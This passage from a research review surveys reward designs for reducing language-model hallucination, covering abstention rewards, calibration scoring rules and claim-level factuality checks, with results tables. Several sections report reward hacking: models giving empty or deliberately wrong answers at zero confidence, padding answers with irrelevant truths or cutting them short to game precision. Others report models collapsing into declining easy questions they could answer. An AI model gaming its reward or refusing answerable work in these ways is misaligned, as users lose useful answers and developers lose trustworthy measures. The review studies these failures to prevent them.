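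KARL tries to avoid the trap by checking whether a group of answers contains at least one correct one. Abstaining is penalized as much as an error if it does, and earns 1 otherwise. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a binary reward instead, so that the model keeps looking for answers. The weakness is that a single lucky guess, at a birthday for example, would count as knowledge. KARL kept more correct answers than TruthRL's reward but made more errors, so which is better depends on how much harm an error does. When wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, KARL scores 26.0 to TruthRL's 23.4 with Llama, but 2.1 to 6.8 with Qwen.

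Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show that a model learning to decline hard questions can start declining easy ones too. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on a separate set of 500 easy questions. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, it continued to answer the easy ones.

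The KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty's effect weakens along with the reward signal as answers become rare. In a single run with a 7B model, the answer rate collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. These experiments made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the results may not apply to a model that can refuse in its own words.

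GRPO can also cancel the penalty a developer has chosen. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If three of four responses abstain and the fourth is wrong, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73. A penalty of 1 would give the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the fourth response is correct instead, it gets +1.73. So once answers are rare, right and wrong ones have equal weight, and the threshold moves to 50%. This doesn't affect TruthRL, whose threshold is already 50%.

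Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL also avoided collapse because of its training questions. In their account, collapse requires questions on which answering everything would lose points on average, which may not be true when the model has documents. That explanation doesn't fit the tests without documents. On CRAG, Qwen trained with the binary reward gave 64.5% wrong answers and 35.3% correct ones, so answering everything would have lost points, but TruthRL still answered about a third of the questions.

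How often a model abstains also depends on how accurately its answers are graded during training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the model trained with TruthRL abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got the rest wrong. A strict check can reject a correct answer because of its wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

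Even a tiny reward for abstaining can make a model abstain on almost every question if answering takes much more work. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia in several steps before answering. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05. Abstaining therefore had the higher expected reward only when the chance of success was below 5%, but the model abstained on 99.9% of questions.

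First fine-tuning the model on 5,000 examples of successful searches prevented this. With an abstention reward of 0.8, the fine-tuned model abstained 44% of the time, and 75% of its answers were right, less than the 80% the threshold rule requires. Zhang, Fan and colleagues did better by setting the reward separately for each question, based on how often the model had answered it correctly beforehand. Their best version got 52.9% of all questions right, and 66.2% of the answers it gave were correct. With a fixed reward of 0.2, those figures were 48.8% and 64.9%.

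In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also vary the abstention reward by question, based on the model's current group of answers. They report no loss of accuracy, but their method beat TruthRL's fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. Rewarding accurate confidence estimates instead can also cause excessive abstention. Two common scoring rules raised a 4B model's abstention rate on maths problems from 3% to about 99% in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026).

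### Outside the training questions

A model that has learned to recognise gaps in its knowledge should still answer other kinds of questions when it can. Wei and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training on CRAG.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 91.3% | 6.4% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 2.7% | 12.7% |

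R-Tuning taught the model to decline almost any maths problem, while TruthRL left the model's maths ability intact. Gao and colleagues found a similar result for TruthRL's reward on GSM8K. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4% and raised its abstention rate from 2.1% to 28.1%. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points. The learned policy can therefore carry over to some new tasks but be too cautious on others.

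Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may benefit less. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its average hallucination rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, a much smaller drop than the 8B model's, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

The tests also used questions with short answers, which a judge can label as correct, wrong or declined. Gao and colleagues note that rewards based on these three labels are less suited to long or open-ended answers. TruthRL applies the same penalty to every error, no matter how harmful the error is.

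## Can a model be trained to state how sure it is?

TruthRL fixes the threshold for answering at 50%, so a developer who wants a different one has to retrain the model. If a model instead stated a probability with each answer, users could choose their own thresholds. Several teams have trained small models to do this. In the best experiments, the stated probabilities were on average within two or three percentage points of how often the answers were right, and accuracy hardly changed. On subjects outside the training data, the probabilities usually improved but were often still far too high.

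### Scores that reward an honest probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. The rule is proper if the expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true chance of being right. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right would have an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 if it stated 30%, but only 0.3 if it stated 0%.

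Squaring the gap solves the problem. This gives the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If p is the true chance of being right and q is the stated probability, the expected penalty is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The stated probability affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p. If the true chance is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3. The developer doesn't need to know the true chance, only whether each answer was right. With SFT, the developer would need an estimated probability for the model to copy.

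The last term leaves a loophole, because it is also zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. A model could escape every penalty by giving each person's birthday as 30 February and stating 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this when they trained a model on the Brier score alone. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

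### Rewarding accuracy and honesty together

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), closes the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = outcome − (stated probability − outcome)²

If the model states its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p − p × (1 − p), or p². A date with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, one with a 20% chance earns 0.04, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

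Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question required information from two paragraphs. The model was given eight paragraphs that included both, one or neither of these, so the correct answer was often uncertain. It wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a probability that its answer was correct.

To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated probability. For each group, they took the gap between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that always states 90% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 30 percentage points. The table gives results on HotpotQA and the average over six other question sets.

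| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Ordinary RLVR, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

After ordinary RLVR, the model stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. A separate classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right, did almost as well. RLCR's main advantage is that a developer has to run only one model. When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, both methods had a calibration error of 10 points, compared with 26 for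 ordinary RLVR.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from having the model analyze its doubts. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose only to 9 points. When they asked the ordinary RLVR model to write one, its error fell only to 34 points. The benefit depends on the starting model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the error from 36 points to 23.

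### When the penalty is too large

Doubling the Brier penalty to improve calibration would give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose when its chance of being correct, p, is below 50%. If it gave its best answer and reported p as its confidence, its expected reward would be p × (2p − 1), which is negative in that range. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn a reward of zero.

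The logarithmic score is another proper rule with this problem. A model that states confidence q scores ln(q) if its answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. A wrong answer loses 4.6 points at a stated confidence of 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, and the penalty has no upper limit. Even with an extra point for being right, a model that states its confidence honestly loses points on average when its chance of being right is below about 65%.

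*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using HotpotQA questions with two documents removed at random. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
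| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the last two rewards, the model lost the largest share of its correct answers on the hard questions, where the rewards most favored giving up. RLCR's combination, in the second row, kept accuracy about the same, which supports the original result with evidence from a different model. Accuracy doesn't always collapse, though. When Damani and colleagues used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, their larger model still got 59.5% right.

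### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loophole without a reward for correctness. The model first answers the question. In a separate step, it states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the logarithmic score trains only this second step. The model can't raise its reward by giving a worse answer, because the training doesn't act on the answer. The researchers also keep the probabilities used in the score from reaching 0% or 100%, so the penalty stays finite.

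After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TriviaQA, its calibration error fell from 34.6 points to 2.3, and its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On QAMPARI, whose questions each have several answers, the error fell from 53.2 points to 8.2 after separate training, with slightly lower accuracy at 24.8%. The method also helped four other models on TriviaQA, but their calibration errors after training ranged from 2.6 points to 14.8.

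A model can have a low calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If it answers about 63% of TriviaQA questions correctly, it could state 63% for every answer and be almost perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore also report how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. On this measure, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 59% to 86%, while a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 82%.

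Damani and colleagues tried a version of this approach. They took a model already trained with RLVR and used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 8 points, compared with 3 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers may help each other, but one comparison isn't enough to establish this.

### Overconfidence inherited from reasoning

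Reading off the probability the model already assigns to its answer would take less work. This worked reasonably well on multiple-choice questions for GPT-4 before preference training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues), a study conducted largely at Amazon, found that this method fails when a model reasons before answering.

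In tests, three Qwen3 models answered multiple-choice questions and labelled prompts as "Safe" or "Unsafe", writing 64 responses to each question. In about 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, the final answer had a probability above 99%, whether or not it was right. Ordinary RLVR can't correct this by favouring responses with more suitable probabilities, because the models hardly ever produce such responses.

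To find out where the certainty came from, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from a different question that had led to a different answer. The models switched to the answer implied by the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 100%. The final word is evidently determined by the conclusion of the preceding text, so its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning pointed to that conclusion rather than how likely the conclusion is to be true.

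Their fix therefore uses GRPO to train the reasoning as usual and a separate part of the objective to adjust the final answer's probability. If the answer is right, training pushes its probability towards 100%. If it is wrong, training pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality, but not so far that the model would choose a different option from the one its reasoning supports.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the repair reduced calibration error by 4 to 8 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and by about 4 points on the safety labels. It lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points. SFT on the answers alone gave even lower calibration error on both tests. For the two larger models, SFT's accuracy was also within about two points of repaired GRPO's, so repaired GRPO was clearly more accurate only for the smallest model.

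The repair's targets don't form a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model labelling prompts as safe or unsafe is right 70% of the time on some kind of prompt. Training pushes the answer's probability towards 100% when the answer is right and towards 50% when it is wrong, so the best compromise is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%. Even if training worked perfectly, the model would still be somewhat overconfident.

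### Letting users set the threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, wanted one model that would suit both cautious users and those willing to accept a guess. They first put a risk threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The threshold had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model refused to answer too often when wrong answers carried no penalty.

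They then trained the model to state a probability and applied the threshold afterwards. If a user chooses 75%, the software withholds any answer whose stated probability is lower. To get a reward that suits every user, they started with 1 point for showing a right answer, −1 for showing a wrong one and 2t − 1 for withholding the answer at threshold t. Averaging this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated probability. This is the RLCR reward, so RLCR can be seen as training a model for every threshold at once.

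Wu and colleagues measure the benefit with a ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They average the numbers of right and wrong answers shown across all thresholds and divide the first average by the second. They then compare this ratio with the one obtained by showing every answer:

gain = log(ratio averaged over thresholds ÷ ratio when showing every answer)

Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 60 wrong, a ratio of 0.67. If it shows an average of 30 right answers and 15 wrong ones across the thresholds, the ratio is 2, three times as high. With a natural logarithm, the gain is about 1.1. A gain of zero means that the stated probabilities didn't help filter out errors.

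The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. In the table, accuracy is the score when the model shows every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary RLVR | 36.1% | 0.101 | 56 points |
| The same model, trained to state one probability | 39.5% | 0.802 | 18 points |
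| The same model, trained to state one for each step | 38.5% | 0.806 | 17 points |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.207 | 16 points |

GPT-5's answers were more reliable than those of the small Qwen model that Wu and colleagues trained. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-5's average ratio would be about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.4 for the Qwen model. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen model's gain of 0.806 far exceeds GPT-5's 0.207, but the gain measures each model against its own starting point. The Qwen model's probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones better, though the calibration errors were about the same. It had also been trained to give a probability on this type of problem, whereas GPT-5 had only been asked for one.

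An even simpler method did better on this test. The researchers did most of the training with PPO, which includes a value model, and they used that model's prediction as the confidence. This gave a gain of 1.202 and a calibration error of 6 points.

### Flagging single steps

Wu and colleagues propose that the model state a probability for each step of a solution, with a short explanation of any doubt. The user sees the full solution, with the steps that fall below the user's threshold highlighted. Withholding the whole solution because of one doubtful step can waste useful work, and deleting only that step may make the rest incomprehensible.

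Training still checks only the final answer, so the researchers had to combine the step probabilities into one. If they multiply them, ten steps at 80% each give about 11% for the whole solution. That might be a fair estimate, even though each step seems fairly likely to be correct. If they take the lowest probability instead, the model can give the solution 11% only by giving at least one step 11%.

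When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the second method had a larger gain (0.301) than multiplication (0.183) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.019). Gemini still had a lower calibration error (13 points compared with 26) because 89% of its steps were correct and it stated high probabilities for nearly all of them. Only 54% of the Qwen model's steps were correct.

### Does calibration carry over to new subjects?

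The table compares calibration errors on questions from outside the training set. For RLCR and the Amazon repair, "without" means the model after ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other two methods, it means the original model.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Error without | Error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | HotpotQA | Six other sets | 46 points | 21 points |
| RLCR | Maths | Five other sets | 49 points | 25 points |
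| Rewarding Doubt | TriviaQA | MedQA (medical exams) | 45 points | 11 points |
| Rewarding Doubt | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | 28 points | 29 points |
| Wu and colleagues | Maths | SimpleQA | 82 points | 46 points |
| Amazon repair, 8B model | Safety labels | XSTest (other safety labels) | 14 points | 6 points |

Training usually helps, but the remaining errors are mostly large. The Amazon repair has the lowest error in the table, but its new test involved the same kind of decision as its training. On CommonsenseQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that their method improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones from 54% to 64% but didn't reduce the calibration error.

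The SimpleQA result needs care because the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 46 points. It probably stated around 50% confidence on average, so a user who took the number literally would expect about half the answers to be correct. Wu and colleagues describe the result as proof that calibration is a learnable skill independent of factual knowledge. Their model's error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45 points, but GPT-5's error on the same questions was 10 points. The value model that had done so well on maths had an error of 67 points.

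A good score on a single new subject can also be luck. Damani and colleagues point out that their ordinary RLVR model seemed well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it stated 85% to 100% confidence for every answer and happened to get about 90% of them right. Their RLCR model was better in general, but when it gave several incompatible answers to the same question on an unfamiliar subject, their probabilities often added up to more than 100%.

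### What the reader sees

A stated probability helps only if software uses it to withhold the answer or a reader takes it into account. If a model wrongly answers "15 June" and adds that it is 5% sure, a grader who ignores the probability will still count the answer as a hallucination.

A reader who sees only the answer may get no benefit, because neither reward requires the answer itself to say "probably" or "I'm not certain". Rewarding Doubt leaves the answer unchanged by design, so an application that hides the confidence score would show the same "15 June" as before. With RLCR, the model writes its doubts and its probability in separately marked sections, which an application could also leave out.

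LACIE, an earlier method that Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare with theirs, comes closer to training how a model expresses confidence in prose. It uses DPO to train the model according to how a second model, acting as the listener, interprets the confidence expressed in its answers. Its reported calibration error on TriviaQA was 12 points, much higher than Rewarding Doubt's 2.3, but the two methods have different aims. A listener model also may not interpret a hedge as a person would.

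None of the four main studies tested whether people make better decisions when they see the probabilities. Wu and colleagues' highlighting would be easier to notice than a number at the end, but they assessed it with another language model, not with readers. One overall number would also be of limited use for longer answers, because someone reading a biography marked "70% sure" wouldn't know which facts to doubt.

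## How is a long answer rewarded when it makes many claims?

Rewards designed for short answers work poorly for long ones, because a long answer, such as a biography, can be mostly right. Several teams have fact-checked long answers during training and based the reward on the results. In two studies of small open models, this lowered the share of false or unsupported claims by 23 to 24 percentage points. But a model can also raise its reward without correcting any errors, by saying less or by adding unnecessary true statements. The methods differ mainly in how they try to prevent this.

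### Checking one claim at a time

In the usual check, a language model splits the answer into single claims, a search program finds passages about each one, and a language model decides whether the passages support it. The software then combines the verdicts into a score, usually factual precision, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Suppose an answer describes Alan Turing as an American mathematician born in 1911. It makes three claims, about his nationality, profession and year of birth. Turing was British and born in 1912, so the passages should support only the claim about his profession, and the factual precision is 1/3.

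FActScore (2023) checks claims against Wikipedia. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses the newer VeriScore, which searches the web and is designed to extract only verifiable claims. KnowRL applies a similar check to a model's reasoning, but the methods below apply it to the answer itself.

The search may also find no evidence for or against a claim. If no page gives Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, VeriScore counts "15 June" as unsupported, just as it would a date that a page contradicts. Other methods let such a claim pass.

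Omissions are hard to score because nobody has a reliable way to list every fact a good biography should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, which could in principle reveal omissions. Its reward also includes a score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

### Choosing the more accurate answer

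The first experiments used claim checking to choose training examples. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, 2023) sampled several answers to each question, scored them automatically, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer the more accurate ones. The method needs no human raters, and *EvidenceRL* (2026) cites it as evidence that automatic factuality scores can work better than human labels.

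In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) later reran two versions of this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on accurate answers raised average precision on biographies from 48.7% to 54.1%, but reduced the average number of correct facts from 17.6 to 5.7. With DPO, the model kept its correct facts, but precision rose only to 50.6%.

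A trained reward model can replace the search for evidence, but it can hallucinate too, and may give a high score to a plausible claim about a person it has no information about. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar content. They found that these reward models made reinforcement learning more effective at improving the accuracy of biographies and plot summaries.

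### Better scores with the same errors

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and the evidence supports 18 of them, so its precision is 0.90. Deleting the two false claims would raise precision to 1.00. But adding five trivial truths, such as that the person had parents, would also raise it, to 23/25 or 0.92, without correcting either error. Cutting the answer to five safe claims would give 1.00, the same as deleting only the false claims, although the reader would lose 13 true statements.

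Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw an extreme case of padding in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

### A separate reward for each claim

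Wen, Lou and colleagues give each claim its own reward, so that one part of an answer can lose points while another gains them. In their method, reinforcement learning for hallucination (RLFH), the model in training also acts as the judge. It extracts the claims from each sentence and compares them with Wikipedia passages. It labels each one correct, hedged but correct, vague, hedged but wrong, or wrong, and grades its informativeness from 1 to 5. The truthfulness reward for a claim is:

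truthfulness reward = weight × f(label) × |g(informativeness)|

The researchers choose the functions f and g by hand. f is positive for correct claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones, while g makes an error about something important cost more than an error about a minor detail. Each sentence also receives a reward for how much it tells the reader:

informativeness reward = weight × log(μ + max(ε, sum of g over the sentence's claims))

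The constants μ and ε set a lower limit. Because of the logarithm, each further claim in a sentence adds less than the one before. A sentence that says almost nothing can lose points.

Suppose a true claim adds 1 to the score, a false one subtracts 1, and a trivial truth adds only 0.2. Leaving aside the informativeness reward, the original 20-claim answer scores 16. Adding five trivial truths raises the score to 17, though the informativeness reward can cancel that gain. Cutting the answer to five safe claims lowers the score to 5, while deleting only the two errors raises it to 18.

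The software places each truthfulness reward at the token where the claim ends. In the Turing example, training can therefore make "American" and "1911" less probable without doing the same to "mathematician". Li and Ng's method does something similar for individual reasoning sentences.

Wen, Lou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested it on other HotpotQA questions, questions from SQuADv2 and biographies.

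| Test | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 65.2% → 71.4% |
| SQuADv2 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 77.7% → 78.6% |
| Biographies | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 48.7% → 55.8% |

The model kept nearly all its correct claims, but the improvement outside HotpotQA was modest, and the share of biography requests it answered fell from 84% to 79%. After the same training, the share Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 73% to 59%, and its correct claims per biography fell from 20.9 to 17.5.

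An earlier version of the experiment tested whether the reward needs to be this detailed. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with the larger Mixtral as the judge. Precision on HotpotQA rose from 56.9% to 63.9% with a single reward for the whole answer, 64.5% with one for each sentence and 65.5% with one for each claim. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on locating the errors. The model trained with claim-level rewards also answered fewer questions (64.5%) than the one trained with a single reward (86.7%), which could account for some of the remaining difference in precision.

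Precision can also improve when answers contain more errors. With claim-level rewards, Vicuna's correct claims per answer rose from 7.4 to 13.1, while its wrong claims rose from 6.3 to 8.3.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues score the answer as a whole but add terms for detail and relevance:

reward = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + detail weight × log(1 + supported claims) + relevance weight × preference

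The preference score is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The extra 1 in the first term avoids division by zero, but it also makes very short answers less rewarding. The table shows the rewards for the example with a relevance weight of 0.1 and a detail weight of 0. The judge is assumed to prefer the original and corrected answers to the starting model's answer, but not the padded or shortened ones.

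| Answer | Plain precision | First term of the reward | With relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 supported claims, 2 unsupported | 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.957 |
| The same, with five trivial truths | 0.92 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| Five safe claims | 1.00 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| The 18 supported claims only | 1.00 | 0.947 | 1.047 |

With the first term alone, an answer with seven safe claims would still score higher (0.875) than the original, and padding would also raise the score. Preventing both depends largely on the judge detecting that the answer has become less useful.

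The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about factual questions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the most precise of ten sampled responses to each of 3,000 prompts. They then trained it with GRPO on another 4,000 prompts, using different versions of the reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

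| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

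Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision but the least preferred answers. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were correct but not very relevant. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by about 6 points, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers slightly more often than the original ones.

The paper presents a reward with three parts, but its main model was trained with the weight on detail set to zero. That model still made 23% more supported claims than the starting model. Even rewarding precision alone didn't reduce the number of true claims, so such rewards risk shortening answers but don't always do so.

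DPO reached almost the same precision as the main model, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute this gap to the main model learning from fresh answers during training. However, they chose the DPO pairs by precision and similar length, not relevance. GRPO's answers were also preferred less often when it rewarded only precision, so the missing relevance signal probably explains some of the gap.

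GPT-4o's preferences measure how useful an answer is, not whether it is true. In the same study, it preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B to the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B 68% of the time, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 10 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's. R1 had done better than V3 when Yao and colleagues tested both on short factual questions, so an advantage in recalling single facts doesn't necessarily carry over to long answers.

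### No reward for an answer with an error

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give no partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is:

reward = 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer, otherwise 0

The method uses a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, to check the whole answer against eight retrieved passages for contradictions, without splitting the answer into claims.

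If the documents contradict the two false claims in the example, the original answer and the padded version both earn 0. The corrected answer and the five safe claims both earn 1. Padding can no longer make up for an error, but the method relies on the KL penalty to discourage cutting claims, because the reward doesn't.

The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* argues that this combination preserves the model's other abilities. The argument uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward ÷ β). Every error-free answer has the same reward and therefore the same multiplier. If the starting model was twice as likely to give a friendly correct answer as a terse one, the best policy will be too. With a small β, the best policy is in effect the starting model with its faulty answers removed.

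This also shows why the model need not abstain on everything, even though "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer. Suppose the starting model gives the right birthday 20% of the time, says "I don't know" 5% of the time and gives wrong dates 75% of the time. If training removes the wrong dates, the model gives the right date 80% of the time and abstains 20% of the time. If the starting model gives the right date only 0.2% of the time and still says "I don't know" 5% of the time, the trained model abstains about 96% of the time. In practice the model must generalise to questions outside its training set, for which there is no list of wrong dates to remove.

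The argument applies to the ratio between any two error-free answers, but not to the overall balance between long and short ones. Suppose the starting model writes 20 claims 90% of the time and five claims 10% of the time. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, 36% of the long answers and 77% of the short ones contain no errors. About 81% of the error-free answers are then long. If each claim has only a 70% chance of being right, just 4% are long. The model's answers therefore won't keep their original length. It should say less about subjects it knows poorly, which may be desirable.

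With a perfect checker, plain precision would give every error-free answer a score of 1.00. Real checkers fail to find support for some true claims, so they score some error-free answers below others. A model can then raise its score by making claims that are easy to support, which are often general or trivial. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this when they trained with VeriScore.

They tested these rewards on Qwen3-8B. In the table, AlpacaEval is the length-adjusted share of general requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to a standard one. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval.

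| Training | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 61.6% |
| DPO, pairs chosen with VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 59.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 62.2% |

Binary RAR beat VeriScore by only about 3 points on long answers, and by more on short questions and AlpacaEval. But the VeriScore reward in this comparison seems to have left out the relevance term. In the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, that term had raised GPT-4o's preference for the trained model from 43.5% to 54.4%. The result is therefore weak evidence against their full reward.

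On Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR lowered the share of unsupported claims in long answers from 66.2% to 37.7%, compared with 46.9% for VeriScore. The model's average score on general tests fell slightly, from 58.7% to 58.2%. However, the researchers stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any of these tests, so they used the same tests to help select the models and to measure their skills.

Biographies by the 8B model became much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore removed an average of about 16 wrong claims and only 0.2 correct ones per biography, which is far better than shortening the text at random.

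In one experiment, setting the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. Yet the main 8B model used 0.001, so developers may need to tune β for each model.

Binary RAR also taught the 8B model to abstain. The model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. By the measure used for TruthRL, it avoided about 18 errors for each correct answer lost on PopQA, and about five on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the model hadn't lost the facts it declined to state.

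A reward of 0 or 1 does not by itself prevent reward hacking. When the researchers turned VeriScore into a binary reward by giving 1 to any answer with a precision above 0.5, the model still became less useful. So did models trained on the share of claims without contradictions, or on a factuality rating from 0 to 10. The researchers attribute their own method's success to the combination of judging the whole answer at once and giving no partial credit.

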